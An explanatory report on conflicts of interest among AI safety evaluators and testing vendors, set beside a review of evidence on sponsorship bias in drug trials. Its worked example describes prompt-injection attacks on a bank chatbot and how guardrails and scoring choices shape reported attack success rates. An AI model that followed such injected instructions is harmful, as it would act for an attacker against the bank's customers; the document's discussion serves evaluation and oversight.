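# Conflicts of interest in commercial AI safety evaluations and what research on funding effects predicts

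## Who tests AI systems for safety, and who pays them?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can cause harm or whether an attacker can make it do so. The companies that build AI models, known as developers, run these tests on their own products. Nonprofit research groups, government institutes and companies that sell security software also run them. Businesses use the published results to choose products, and governments increasingly use them to decide what rules AI companies need.

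Nearly all of these testers stand to gain or lose from what they find. A developer wants to sell the model it tests. A security company that reports a weakness often sells the remedy, and an outside evaluator may need the developer's permission to test the next model. Drug companies have similarly paid for many of the trials of their own drugs for decades, and medical researchers have measured how a sponsor's interest changes the reported results.

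Concern about conflicts of interest is more recent in AI. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complaining that under standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside testing has grown since then, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported open questions about the field's independence even as the developers Anthropic and OpenAI expanded their work with outside evaluators.

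### What an evaluation consists of

Almost every evaluation has four parts. Someone writes or collects the test inputs, for example a hundred messages asking for help with a crime. Someone chooses the system to test, which may be a bare model or a model behind a guardrail (software that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it judges harmful). The outputs are then scored, for example by a human reader, a list of forbidden phrases or a second AI model following written instructions. Finally, someone writes a report and picks which numbers go into it.

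Suppose a bank puts a guardrail in front of a chatbot that reads customers' messages and can act on their accounts. A tester sends 200 messages. Half are ordinary questions, and half contain a prompt injection, which is text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The guardrail blocks 90 of the 100 attacks, so its recall, the share of harmful inputs it blocks, is 90%. It also blocks 5 of the 100 ordinary questions, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it blocks, is 5%. Ten attacks reach the chatbot, which ignores four and follows six. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that the judge counts as having produced the forbidden behaviour, is 6 out of 100, or 6%.

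Small choices in method change these figures a lot. A tester who counts only the ten attacks that got past the guardrail, rather than all hundred, reports a success rate of 60% instead of 6%. If the chatbot only half obeyed in two of the six successful attacks, a lenient judge won't count those two, and the rate drops to 4%. Recall alone means little, since a guardrail that blocks every message scores 100%. The 5% false positive rate is worse than it looks, because most real traffic is harmless. If the bank receives 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are attacks, the guardrail will stop nine attacks and about 500 messages from honest customers.

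Competent people make such decisions without noticing them, and nobody in this example has lied. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that outsiders who repeat a developer's test often find problems of this sort, such as mistakes in how the developer ran the test, results that shift with minor changes of wording, or scoring methods with unrecognised biases.

Commercial testers mostly sell security testing rather than safety testing. Stanford HAI reports a distinction drawn by Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting software flaws. Cohen uses "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from the outside world and "AI safety" to mean protecting the outside world from AI. Prompt injection involves both, since an attacker who takes over a bank's chatbot can then harm the bank's customers.

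### Conflict of interest and bias

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could influence a professional judgment, whether or not it does. A safety evaluator's primary duty is to describe the system accurately, and the secondary interest might be a fee, a product to sell, continued access to unreleased models, or a friendship. Because the term describes a situation, an observer can establish a conflict from contracts and share registers without examining any results, and finding one is not an accusation of misconduct.

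METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, applies a test of this kind to itself. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy, which requires staff to write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable, unaffiliated person who read the description would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. The question is about warranted trust, so the answer can be yes even if the assessment is correct.

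Bias is an error in the result that leans one way. Small samples also cause errors, but some are too high and others too low, so they cancel out over many repetitions, while bias remains. Bias may come from a conflict of interest or from another cause, such as a badly written judge. It can also arise when every published number is correct, if the evaluator chooses which results to release based on what they show (selective publication).

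Bias in AI testing is hard to detect directly because there is usually no true figure to compare with the reported one. A model's attack success rate depends on which attacks the tester tried, and no set of attacks is the correct one. Medical researchers address a similar problem by comparing groups of studies. They look for a funding effect, which is a tendency for studies funded by a party to favour that party more than similar studies funded by others do. This comparison requires testers with different interests, so it matters who the testers are.

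### Five kinds of evaluator

Before release, only the developer can test its model without asking anyone's permission. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process carried out by internal teams. Assessors first check whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough to proceed. Developers also decide what to tell the public afterwards. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had identified six new incidents and then proposed a scheme for publicly reporting such events. The scheme is voluntary and brings in third-party auditors for the more complex cases.

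Security vendors sell products or services that test or protect AI systems, and many do both. One example is Fiddler AI, a Californian start-up. Deutscher (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* that developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) use Fiddler's platform to look for risks before launch. Once the agent is running, they can use Centor, Fiddler's own set of models, to filter malicious prompts and block harmful output. A customer whose test goes badly therefore has a reason to buy the protection as well.

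Other evaluators work under an agreement with the developer whose model they test. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models, is one of four organisations that OpenAI named in November 2026 as "embedded assessors". An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator (an organisation that tests a system it did not build) whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. How closely OpenAI's version fits that description is disputed, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who think it falls well short. Such an agreement can create a conflict even without a fee, because access to an unreleased model is valuable to an organisation that studies such models. Other evaluators are ordinary paid contractors. Curi notes that the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates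 AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI told her that many existing evaluations look only at performance and omit critical checks. He may well be right, but he has a financial interest in the claim because his employer sells evaluations.

METR is one of the nonprofits that rely on donations. It says it takes no money from frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up and support many evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. His evidence on funding and careers establishes conflicts in the sense above, but not whether any METR result would have been different with other donors.

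Government institutes don't sell products or depend on donors, but they do answer to politicians. The US institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that a White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about CAISSI's independence.

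Institutes also differ in how much control they have over their own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. The published record contains no evidence that Kenyan staff ran a model themselves.

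The table gives the usual arrangement for each kind of evaluator. Individual agreements differ.

| Kind of evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who controls access to the system | Who can stop publication | What else the evaluator sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing its own model | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The model itself |
| Security vendor | The vendor, for tests it publishes; the customer, for private tests | The vendor itself, or the customer | The developer, through its terms of use; the customer, for its own systems | The vendor, or the customer who ordered the test | Guardrails, testing software, consulting |
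| Evaluator under contract | The developer, in money, access or both | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract | More assessments, to the same developer and its rivals |
| Nonprofit living on donations | Foundations and individual donors | The nonprofit proposes; for unreleased models the developer must agree | The developer, for unreleased models | The nonprofit, unless an access agreement gives the developer a say | Usually nothing, but it needs the next grant |
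| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government | The developer, unless a law compels it | The government | Nothing |

Funding varies a great deal from row to row, but access varies much less, and developers control access to unreleased models in almost every case. A promise to take no developer money therefore only partly establishes an evaluator's independence. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and interpretation, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the means of testing. They add that the evaluator must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep operating over time. An evaluator can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, it might be free to publish whatever it likes but depend on computing credits that a supplier can cancel.

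In their scoring, they treat a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls while the grant lasts, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will. They treat a company's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. This is sensible for a single project, but it largely leaves out renewal, when the donor's wishes matter again.

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it, so the developer has less control over testing, though still some. Account holders can usually see only inputs and outputs, which is too little for some kinds of audit, and researchers who probe models too aggressively risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

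The term "third-party assessment" also covers kinds of work that differ greatly in their value as a check. The Frontier Model Forum lists three. In confirmation, outsiders repeat the developer's tests or review its reasoning. In robustness work, they apply their own methods. In supplementation, they provide expertise the developer lacks, such as in biology, to help it design an internal test. The Forum says supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding capacity, so outside experts' involvement in a test is weak evidence that anyone independent checked the result. According to the Forum, developers also choose when to bring assessors in and how deep their assessment goes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly built system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

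### The commercial market in 2026

Of the groups in the table, security vendors are changing fastest, because larger companies are buying them. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, described bringing AI tools in-house as a theme of the year's mergers. Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counted 37 cybersecurity deals of all kinds in October.

The purchase that bears most directly on testing was by a developer, OpenAI, which announced on 9 March 2026 that it was acquiring Promptfoo (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo's software automatically attacks AI applications to find weaknesses such as prompt injection and data leaks. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had 23 staff, that more than 350,000 developers had used its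 tool, and that it had users at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies. Investors had reportedly valued it at $86 million after a funding round in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. Both companies said the closing was subject to customary conditions.

People use Promptfoo to test models from many developers, including OpenAI's competitors. The founders wrote that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting a range of providers. Open code is a real safeguard because rivals can read it and rerun the tests. But once the sale closes, OpenAI will decide which attacks go into the standard set and which ones to keep up to date, even though its own models are among those tested. Comparing the standard test sets from before and after the sale would be a simple way to see whether the owner makes a difference.

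CrowdStrike, a large American security company, has gone furthest in combining testing with protection. It had already announced the purchase of the AI security firm Pangea (CrowdStrike, 2025) when, on 3 November 2026, it announced that it would also buy Dreadnode and Fiddler. It said Dreadnode would provide automated testing to find and fix weaknesses before AI systems go into use (CrowdStrike, 2026). A companion release said Fiddler would let businesses see what each of their agents did and why (CrowdStrike, 2026). Deutscher cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two would cost $495 million together, about four-fifths of it for Fiddler.

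Dreadnode simulates attacks using more than 100 tactics and ranks the faults it finds by severity. CrowdStrike plans to feed those findings into Falcon Guardian, its product for protecting AI agents, which will recommend improvements. CrowdStrike tells buyers on its product page that "Only runtime stops what is going wrong". Runtime is the stage when an agent is already working and Guardian is monitoring it. A business that wants its faults fixed quickly may prefer to get testing and protection from one supplier, but this arrangement provides poor evidence of whether the business needed the protection or whether a competitor's product would have worked as well.

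Two smaller firms that test and protect AI systems were acquired in August 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reported that Anaconda, which distributes programming tools for data science and AI, had bought Enkrypt AI. Two weeks later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026) reported that the network security company Fortinet had bought Virtue AI, a start-up whose products include automated checks of AI systems and protection for them. AI developers have also been buying companies, not all of them testing firms. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, reported Anthropic's purchase of a company whose technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system is using it. The purchase gives Anthropic a security product but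 no control over anyone's test results.

Some vendors remain independent and are raising large sums. HiddenLayer, based in Austin, raised $100 million in September, which it will spend on protecting AI agents while they run (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). This investment is going to fewer companies. In an interview, the market analyst Jonathan Care discussed a third quarter in which investment rose by about half over the previous quarter while the number of deals fell at every stage (Zorz, 2026, *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*).

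Testers with no stake in the results have no comparable source of income. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies being tested, lists sustainable funding for assessment among the unsolved problems. Care expects stand-alone prompt injection detectors to be absorbed into larger security products and the model providers' own guardrails. If he is right, businesses will increasingly buy a model, its guardrails and the tests of both from the same company.

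## How often do industry-sponsored drug trials favour the sponsor?

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis et al., 2023) examined the 600 most-cited clinical trials published after 2018. Companies were the sole funders of 303 trials and co-funded another 106. In 364 of those 409 trials, or 89%, the conclusion favoured the sponsor's treatment.

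This shows how often sponsors get the answer they want, but not whether their money influenced it. Trials of drugs that work probably attract more citations than trials of drugs that don't, whoever paid. Siena and colleagues also scored only the industry-funded trials on this outcome, so they had no comparison group.

### The Cochrane review

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review published in 2017 by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, is the usual reference for how sponsored trials compare with others. (Cochrane is an international organisation that reviews medical evidence.) The reviewers drew on 75 papers, each comparing the results of a set of drug or device studies according to who paid for them. The search for papers ended in 2015, so the figures describe an older generation of trials. The table gives the main pooled results, comparing sponsored studies with the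 rest.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable harms results | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio is one proportion divided by another. If, for illustration, 50 of every 100 trials without industry money find that the drug works, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials do. The 95% interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 59 to 69. If the figure for trials without industry money were 70, the same ratio would give 89. At 80 it would give more than 100, so the ratio can't hold in a field where nearly every trial succeeds.

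The gap is real but not enormous. Even if sponsorship caused all of it, 50 of those 64 results would have been favourable anyway. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low, although the ratio for conclusions is slightly larger (67 favourable conclusions per hundred against 50).

The reviewers describe the harms results as "similar", which is misleading for an estimate this imprecise. If 30 of every 100 other trials report a reassuring safety result, the best estimate for sponsored trials is 41, but the interval runs from 19 to 88. Sponsored trials could report reassuring safety results much more often than other trials, or considerably less often. Four papers are too few to tell which, and the reviewers rated this evidence as very low in quality.

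The ratio of 0.83 means that conclusions match results 0.83 times as often in sponsored trials as in other trials. If they match in 90 of every 100 other trials, they match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. The finding is fragile because the interval from six papers only just excludes 1, the value for no difference. An earlier version of the review, summarised in *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, used five papers and found almost the same ratio, 0.84, but its interval of 0.70 to 1.01 just includes 1.

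### Sponsored trials pass the usual quality checks

The sponsored trials were no sloppier than the others. Reviewers of medical trials have a standard set of checks: whether the trial assigned patients to treatments at random (sequence generation), whether the staff who enrolled patients could foresee the next assignment (allocation concealment), and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment (blinding). They also check how many patients dropped out and whether the authors left out outcomes they had planned to report.

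Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on any of these except blinding, which was satisfactory more often in the sponsored studies. If 60 of every 100 other studies had satisfactory blinding, about 75 of every 100 sponsored studies would. In the earlier version, four of the nine papers on the question found no difference, and five found less risk of bias in the sponsored studies.

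Companies are also relatively open about some parts of their trials. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a sample of 326 protocols approved in 2012. Industry sponsors had posted results in a public registry for 150 of their 179 trials, while investigators who sponsored their own trials had done so for 23 of 147. Among the most-cited trials, Siena and colleagues found full protocols for 92% of those funded only by industry and 72% of the others. But outsiders could already get raw data for only one of the 303 industry trials, compared with 15 of the other 297.

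A reader who grades a sponsored trial with the standard checklist will usually find no sign of bias, even though sponsored trials are more likely than others to favour the sponsor's drug. Either the checklist misses some bias, or the difference has another cause.

### Does industry money make drugs look stronger?

Counting favourable trials is a crude measure, because a trial that barely favours a drug counts the same as one that shows a large benefit. Nineteen papers in the Cochrane review compared effect sizes, but they reported their data too differently for anyone to pool them.

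Later researchers have done better by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of trials on much the same question. They use a measure called a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of a heart attack, for example, are the number of patients who have one divided by the number who don't. An odds ratio divides the odds on the drug by the odds on the comparison treatment, so 0.80 means that the drug cut the odds by 20%. The ratio of odds ratios divides the odds ratio from commercially funded trials by the odds ratio from the other trials. A result below 1 means that the commercially funded trials showed a larger benefit.

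Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight studies of this kind, covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which is consistent with funding making no difference. They also split the eight studies by what each had measured, as planned in advance. Studies of commercial funding as such gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), which is, if anything, an effect in the opposite direction. Studies of whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97).

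Nejstgaard and colleagues describe the 0.88 as an exaggeration of 12%, but that is 12% of the odds ratio, not of the benefit. If independent trials show a drug cutting the odds of a heart attack by 20%, a ratio of 0.88 would make that about 30%, a difference that would matter to a patient. The result is only suggestive, because the groups of studies being compared may differ in other ways, and Nejstgaard and colleagues call for confirmation.

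A larger project called COMFIT may supply it. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes the project's database, which merges other teams' data and covers 4,936 trials in 554 meta-analyses. The preliminary ratio is 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), but it comes from only about a fifth of the database and is not the main analysis. The main results were expected in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark and CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*.

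Some studies have looked for a funding effect and not found one. The most informative is *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues, 2023), which covered 164 trials of cardiovascular drugs from five leading journals. It counted a trial as industry-funded only if a company took part in its design, conduct or analysis, which is close to the "influence" that seemed to matter in the eight pooled studies. Its ratio for industry funding was 1.01 (0.93 to 1.09), where numbers above 1 mean larger benefits in industry trials. The 0.88 above uses the opposite scale and would be about 1.14 here, which lies outside that interval. Taken at face value, this is evidence against an effect of that size in heart drugs.

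I would be slow to take it at face value, if only because the comparison group is so small. -

Companies had funded 144 of the 164 trials, which leaves 20 for comparison. A breakdown elsewhere in the same paper adds up to 132 company-funded trials and 32 others, which is less uneven but still unbalanced. Any group of similar drugs in which companies paid for every trial adds nothing to the estimate. The trials also measured deaths, heart attacks and strokes, which leave less room for judgement than a pain score does.

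*Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* covers 178 hand surgery trials and likewise reports no link between conflicts of interest and results that favour the funder. This evidence is weaker because, even if the trials had split evenly into two groups, a true difference between 64% and 50% favourable results would have failed to reach statistical significance slightly more than half the time.

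### Companies may simply back better drugs

There is an innocent explanation for much of this. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $21.4 million for the median late-stage industry trial. A company that spends that much will want good reason to expect success, while a public funder may prefer questions whose answer is uncertain. If companies only ran trials with a 64% chance of a favourable result and public funders ran trials with a 50% chance, the risk ratio would be about 1.27, as in the Cochrane review, even if every trial were honest and every result correct.

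Trial size could add to the gap. A larger trial is more likely to detect a real benefit, so if sponsored trials are larger, a larger share of them will reach statistical significance even when the drugs are equally good.

Comparing trials within a meta-analysis removes most of the drug-selection problem, because the trials test similar treatments. COMFIT takes this approach because, as Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues warn, earlier studies often compared trials that differed in more than their funding. The gap between sponsored and independent trials looks less secure in these closer comparisons, which is consistent with drug selection explaining part of the 1.27. But drug selection alone can't easily explain the preliminary 0.90. Nor can it easily explain why sponsored authors' conclusions match their own results less often, since a better drug should improve both. Oostrom (2024), covered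 by Drug Discovery News, used a stricter test for psychiatric drugs that holds the drug fixed and changes only the sponsor.

### Should funding count as a bias in its own right?

Cochrane reviewers grade each included trial with a risk-of-bias tool, and they have long argued over whether the tool should have an entry for funding. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the Cochrane review on sponsorship, thinks it should, because funding source fits the definition of bias and evidence links it to results. She argues that her opponents assume reviewers can identify every way bias enters a trial and measure each one perfectly. In Medical Xpress (2017), she noted that no standard tool includes industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

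In *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, the statistician Jonathan Sterne (2013) takes the opposing view. He accepts that conflicts of interest are "a huge problem" in medical research, but argues that a funding entry would misidentify the source of the bias. He says that skilled professionals run industry trials to detailed written procedures, and he sees little evidence that these trials use worse methods or involve more fraud. He thinks the problem lies mainly in unreported outcomes, unreported trials and the choice of comparison treatment.

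One of his examples is the flu drug Tamiflu. Each published trial might be perfectly accurate, so he sees little sense in marking those trials down. The meta-analysis is biased, because it almost certainly lacks the negative trials. Another example is VIGOR, a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) sponsored by its maker, Merck. The published results showed that patients on rofecoxib had about five times the risk of a heart attack of patients on an older drug, naproxen. The authors, all of whom worked for Merck or had financial ties to it, suggested that naproxen protects the heart. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, by which time an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

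Sterne wants reviewers to present conflicts of interest as context, search harder for missing results when a company has supplied most of the evidence, and look closely at what the company chose as the comparison. Sterne seems right about where the bias arises, but the advice is hard to follow because reviewers can't always find unpublished trials.

Bero and Sterne can both cite the Cochrane review in their favour. Lundh and colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias which standard assessments cannot explain, as Bero argues. But drug selection could account for part of the unexplained gap, and "bias" would be the wrong word for that part. They also found no difference in selective outcome reporting, one of the problems Sterne blames. This finding is only weak evidence against him because, as he also argues, the tool measures selective reporting badly, with reviewers often marking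 it "unclear" and disagreeing with one another.

If the distinction between funding and influence holds up, a yes-or-no entry for industry money would be too crude. Lundh and Hróbjartsson are leading work on a separate tool, TACIT, for addressing conflicts of interest in trials. Cochrane Denmark and CEBMO expected its main publication in 2026.

### How much support, and what kind?

A company can pay for a whole trial, donate the drug, lend a statistician or pay the lead author for speeches. Hardly anyone has properly studied which of these affect a trial's results, or how much money it takes. Hilda Bastian's PLOS Blogs post *There’s Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* describes a 2022 review by Scott Graham and colleagues, who found no adequate study of the amount of sponsorship and very little on the type. Only one study had looked at donated drugs, and it showed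 no effect, but Bastian thinks it was too small to settle the question. She adds that the Cochrane review doesn't precisely define sponsorship.

A few findings hint that a sponsor's control over a trial affects its conclusions. Among the most-cited trials, Siena and colleagues found conclusions favouring the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry funding and 80% of those with mixed funding. In *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry*, Ornelas, Pazini and colleagues (2024) compared 82 industry-funded trials. Conclusions favoured the drug in 81% of trials where the sponsor held the data and publishing rights, against 64% where it didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer for calls for further studies, which appeared in 26% of reports from the first group and 68% from the second.

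Authors' personal financial ties may matter separately from the trial's funding. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study of 190 trials in which the odds of a positive result were about three times as high when an author had a financial tie. Adjusting for who funded the trial did not shrink the association. They also say there is no clear consensus on how much conflicted funding is too much, or whether more money means more bias.

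Poor records make funding effects harder to study. The same guide cites a review of five studies in which the funding sources listed in protocols or registries differed from those in the published articles in a median of 45% of cases. In the COMFIT database, 35% of trials had no reported funding source. If trials with undeclared company money are counted as independent, the measured funding effect will tend to be smaller than the real one. Independent trials are also not always neutral, since public bodies and charities can want a particular answer too, though researchers have studied them much less.

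## Does the money cause the difference, and by what route?

The best test of whether sponsorship changes results would compare trials that differ only in who paid for them. Oostrom (2024) came close to this in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by studying psychiatric drugs, since companies, universities and public bodies have often tested the same two drugs against each other.

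One of her examples is Effexor, an antidepressant that Wyeth introduced in 1993. Over the next 15 years or so, Wyeth paid for trials comparing it with Prozac, a rival drug from Eli Lilly. Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only 1 of the 3 trials with other funding. All 17 were double-blind randomised trials of the same two drugs, so Wyeth having a better drug can't explain the gap. But 17 trials are too few to prove much, because chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in eight if funding made no difference.

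### The same drugs with different sponsors

Oostrom extended the comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics (drugs mainly for schizophrenia). She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author or appeared in the authors' declarations of interest.

The antidepressant paroxetine illustrates the method. In trials where paroxetine was sponsored, 47% of patients on the drug responded and 31% of patients on a placebo did, a lead of 16 percentage points. In trials where it was not sponsored, the figures were 25% and 23%, a lead of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship is the difference between the two leads, 14 points. Comparing leads rather than raw response rates accounts for patients doing better in some trials than in others, whatever they take. The paroxetine estimate is uncertain because the 2-point lead comes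 from a single trial. But in 31 of the 42 drug combinations that Oostrom could compare this way, the difference favoured the sponsor.

Across all the trials, sponsorship raised a drug's reported efficacy by 0.17 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27). That is about half the average lead over the placebo or the weakest treatment in the trial, which was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of coming out best in its trial by 28 percentage points. The average chance across all treatment groups was 39%.

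Oostrom found that companies do fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and academics do, which is the innocent explanation offered for the funding gap. She also found that they test a given drug against weaker comparators. Neither practice can explain the 0.17 gap, because she compared only trials that tested the same drug against the same comparator.

The size of the effect also depended on who funded the comparison trials. It was 0.25 when she used only company-funded trials, comparing one maker's with another's, and 0.16 when she compared company trials with unsponsored ones. This difference would be expected if sponsors influence results, since two rival companies would each favor their own product, while a university would favor neither.

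Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so some doubt remains. Sponsored trials of a given pair of drugs took place about four years earlier on average, and a drug may look unusually good around the time of its approval. Allowing for this reduced the estimate to 0.14. Giving larger trials more weight reduced it further, to 0.10. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which is compatible with no effect. The evidence that sponsorship itself changes reported results is therefore good for antidepressants and much weaker for antipsychotics. Raters score both kinds of drug on partly subjective scales, so the size of the effect may not carry over to drugs with more objective outcomes.

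### How much is design and how much is publication?

A sponsor can influence a result by designing the trial in its own favour or by choosing what to publish afterwards. Oostrom tried to work out how much each contributes.

To test whether trial design explained the effect, she predicted how well each drug should do from the trial's length, size and dose, the dropout rate, and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness. If sponsors chose conditions that favored their drugs, the predictions for sponsored drugs should have been higher. The difference was only 0.006, or about 4% of the sponsorship effect. But the 95% interval runs from -38% to 45%, so design might explain nearly half of the effect or might work against sponsors. The estimate also leaves out features she couldn't measure, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients.

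To study publication, she used data on 77 trials that never appeared in a journal. An extra standard deviation of efficacy raised a sponsored drug's chance of publication by about 15 percentage points. For unsponsored drugs, the increase was about 3 points, which could be noise. If journals rejecting dull results were the only cause, both groups should show a similar pattern.

Adding the 77 unpublished trials to the published ones cut the sponsorship effect by about 20%. Other unpublished trials certainly exist, so Oostrom used a public registry to estimate how many. Her data contained results for only 23% of the 163 suitable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. She therefore assumed that about four trials had taken place for every one in her data. If that ratio applies only to the unpublished trials, so that each of the 77 represents four, the sponsorship effect falls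 by about half. If it applies to the whole sample, and all the missing trials resemble the 77, the effect falls by about 90%.

These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Sponsorship has the same effect in the unseen trials as in the 77.
- The registry lists every trial that took place after 2005.
- Her data already include every registered trial that will ever be published.
- A ratio from 2006 to 2010 also holds for trials from earlier decades.

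The first is the hardest to check because it concerns trials that nobody outside the companies has seen. Some registered trials may have stopped early and had no result to hide. Oostrom calls the calculation "back-of-the-envelope" and warns that the standard errors are large, so 50% and 90% are better read as two scenarios than as the ends of a confidence interval. Her finding that the sponsorship effect shrank after journals began requiring preregistration also suggests that selective publication contributes to the effect.

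### Choosing the comparator and its dose

The 4% figure for design doesn't cover the choice of competitor, which Oostrom held fixed. We also can't learn much from it about how a company treats the competitor's drug once the trial begins. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) looked at this in head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotics.

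Heres and colleagues took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials, replaced the drug names with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and hid the doses. Two doctors who didn't know the sponsor then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's. The researchers also compared trials of the same two drugs funded by different makers, and 18 of those 21 reports favoured the sponsor's drug.

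The three claims in their title can't all be right if the drugs have a consistent order of efficacy. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies and found that olanzapine reduced symptoms more than risperidone or quetiapine, and that risperidone reduced them more than quetiapine. On that evidence, the first two claims are right and the third, that quetiapine beats olanzapine, is backwards, so some sponsors were advertising a real advantage.

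Two of the authors then read the full reports, looking for design choices that could have helped the sponsor. The clearest case was risperidone. By the mid-1990s, several studies had suggested that the best dose was 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working any better. Its manufacturer ran trials at 2 to 6 mg. Competitors' trials consistently used higher doses, and some allowed up to 12 mg or left out the 4 mg dose. Several trials gave too little olanzapine instead, capping it at 15 mg a day when the most effective dose was 20 mg.

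How fast doctors raise the dose can also matter. Some of these drugs need a gradual increase, so a short trial may end before they take full effect, while a fast increase may cause more side effects. The standard for calling two drugs equivalent also varied. In some trials, a drug would count as no worse than its competitor if it achieved only a little over 60% of the competitor's effect.

Heres and colleagues stress that they have no proof that any of these choices changed a result. Finding out would require repeating a trial with the doubtful feature corrected. They describe most of the problems as subtle and don't accuse the sponsors of deliberately misleading anyone. As a practical safeguard, they suggest asking the competitor to propose the dose for its own drug.

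Oostrom found no sign that doses explained the sponsorship effect, which seems to conflict with these findings. But she used starting or minimum doses, so a trial that let risperidone rise to 12 mg could look the same in her data as one that stopped at 6 mg. Also, about three-quarters of her data came from antidepressant trials.

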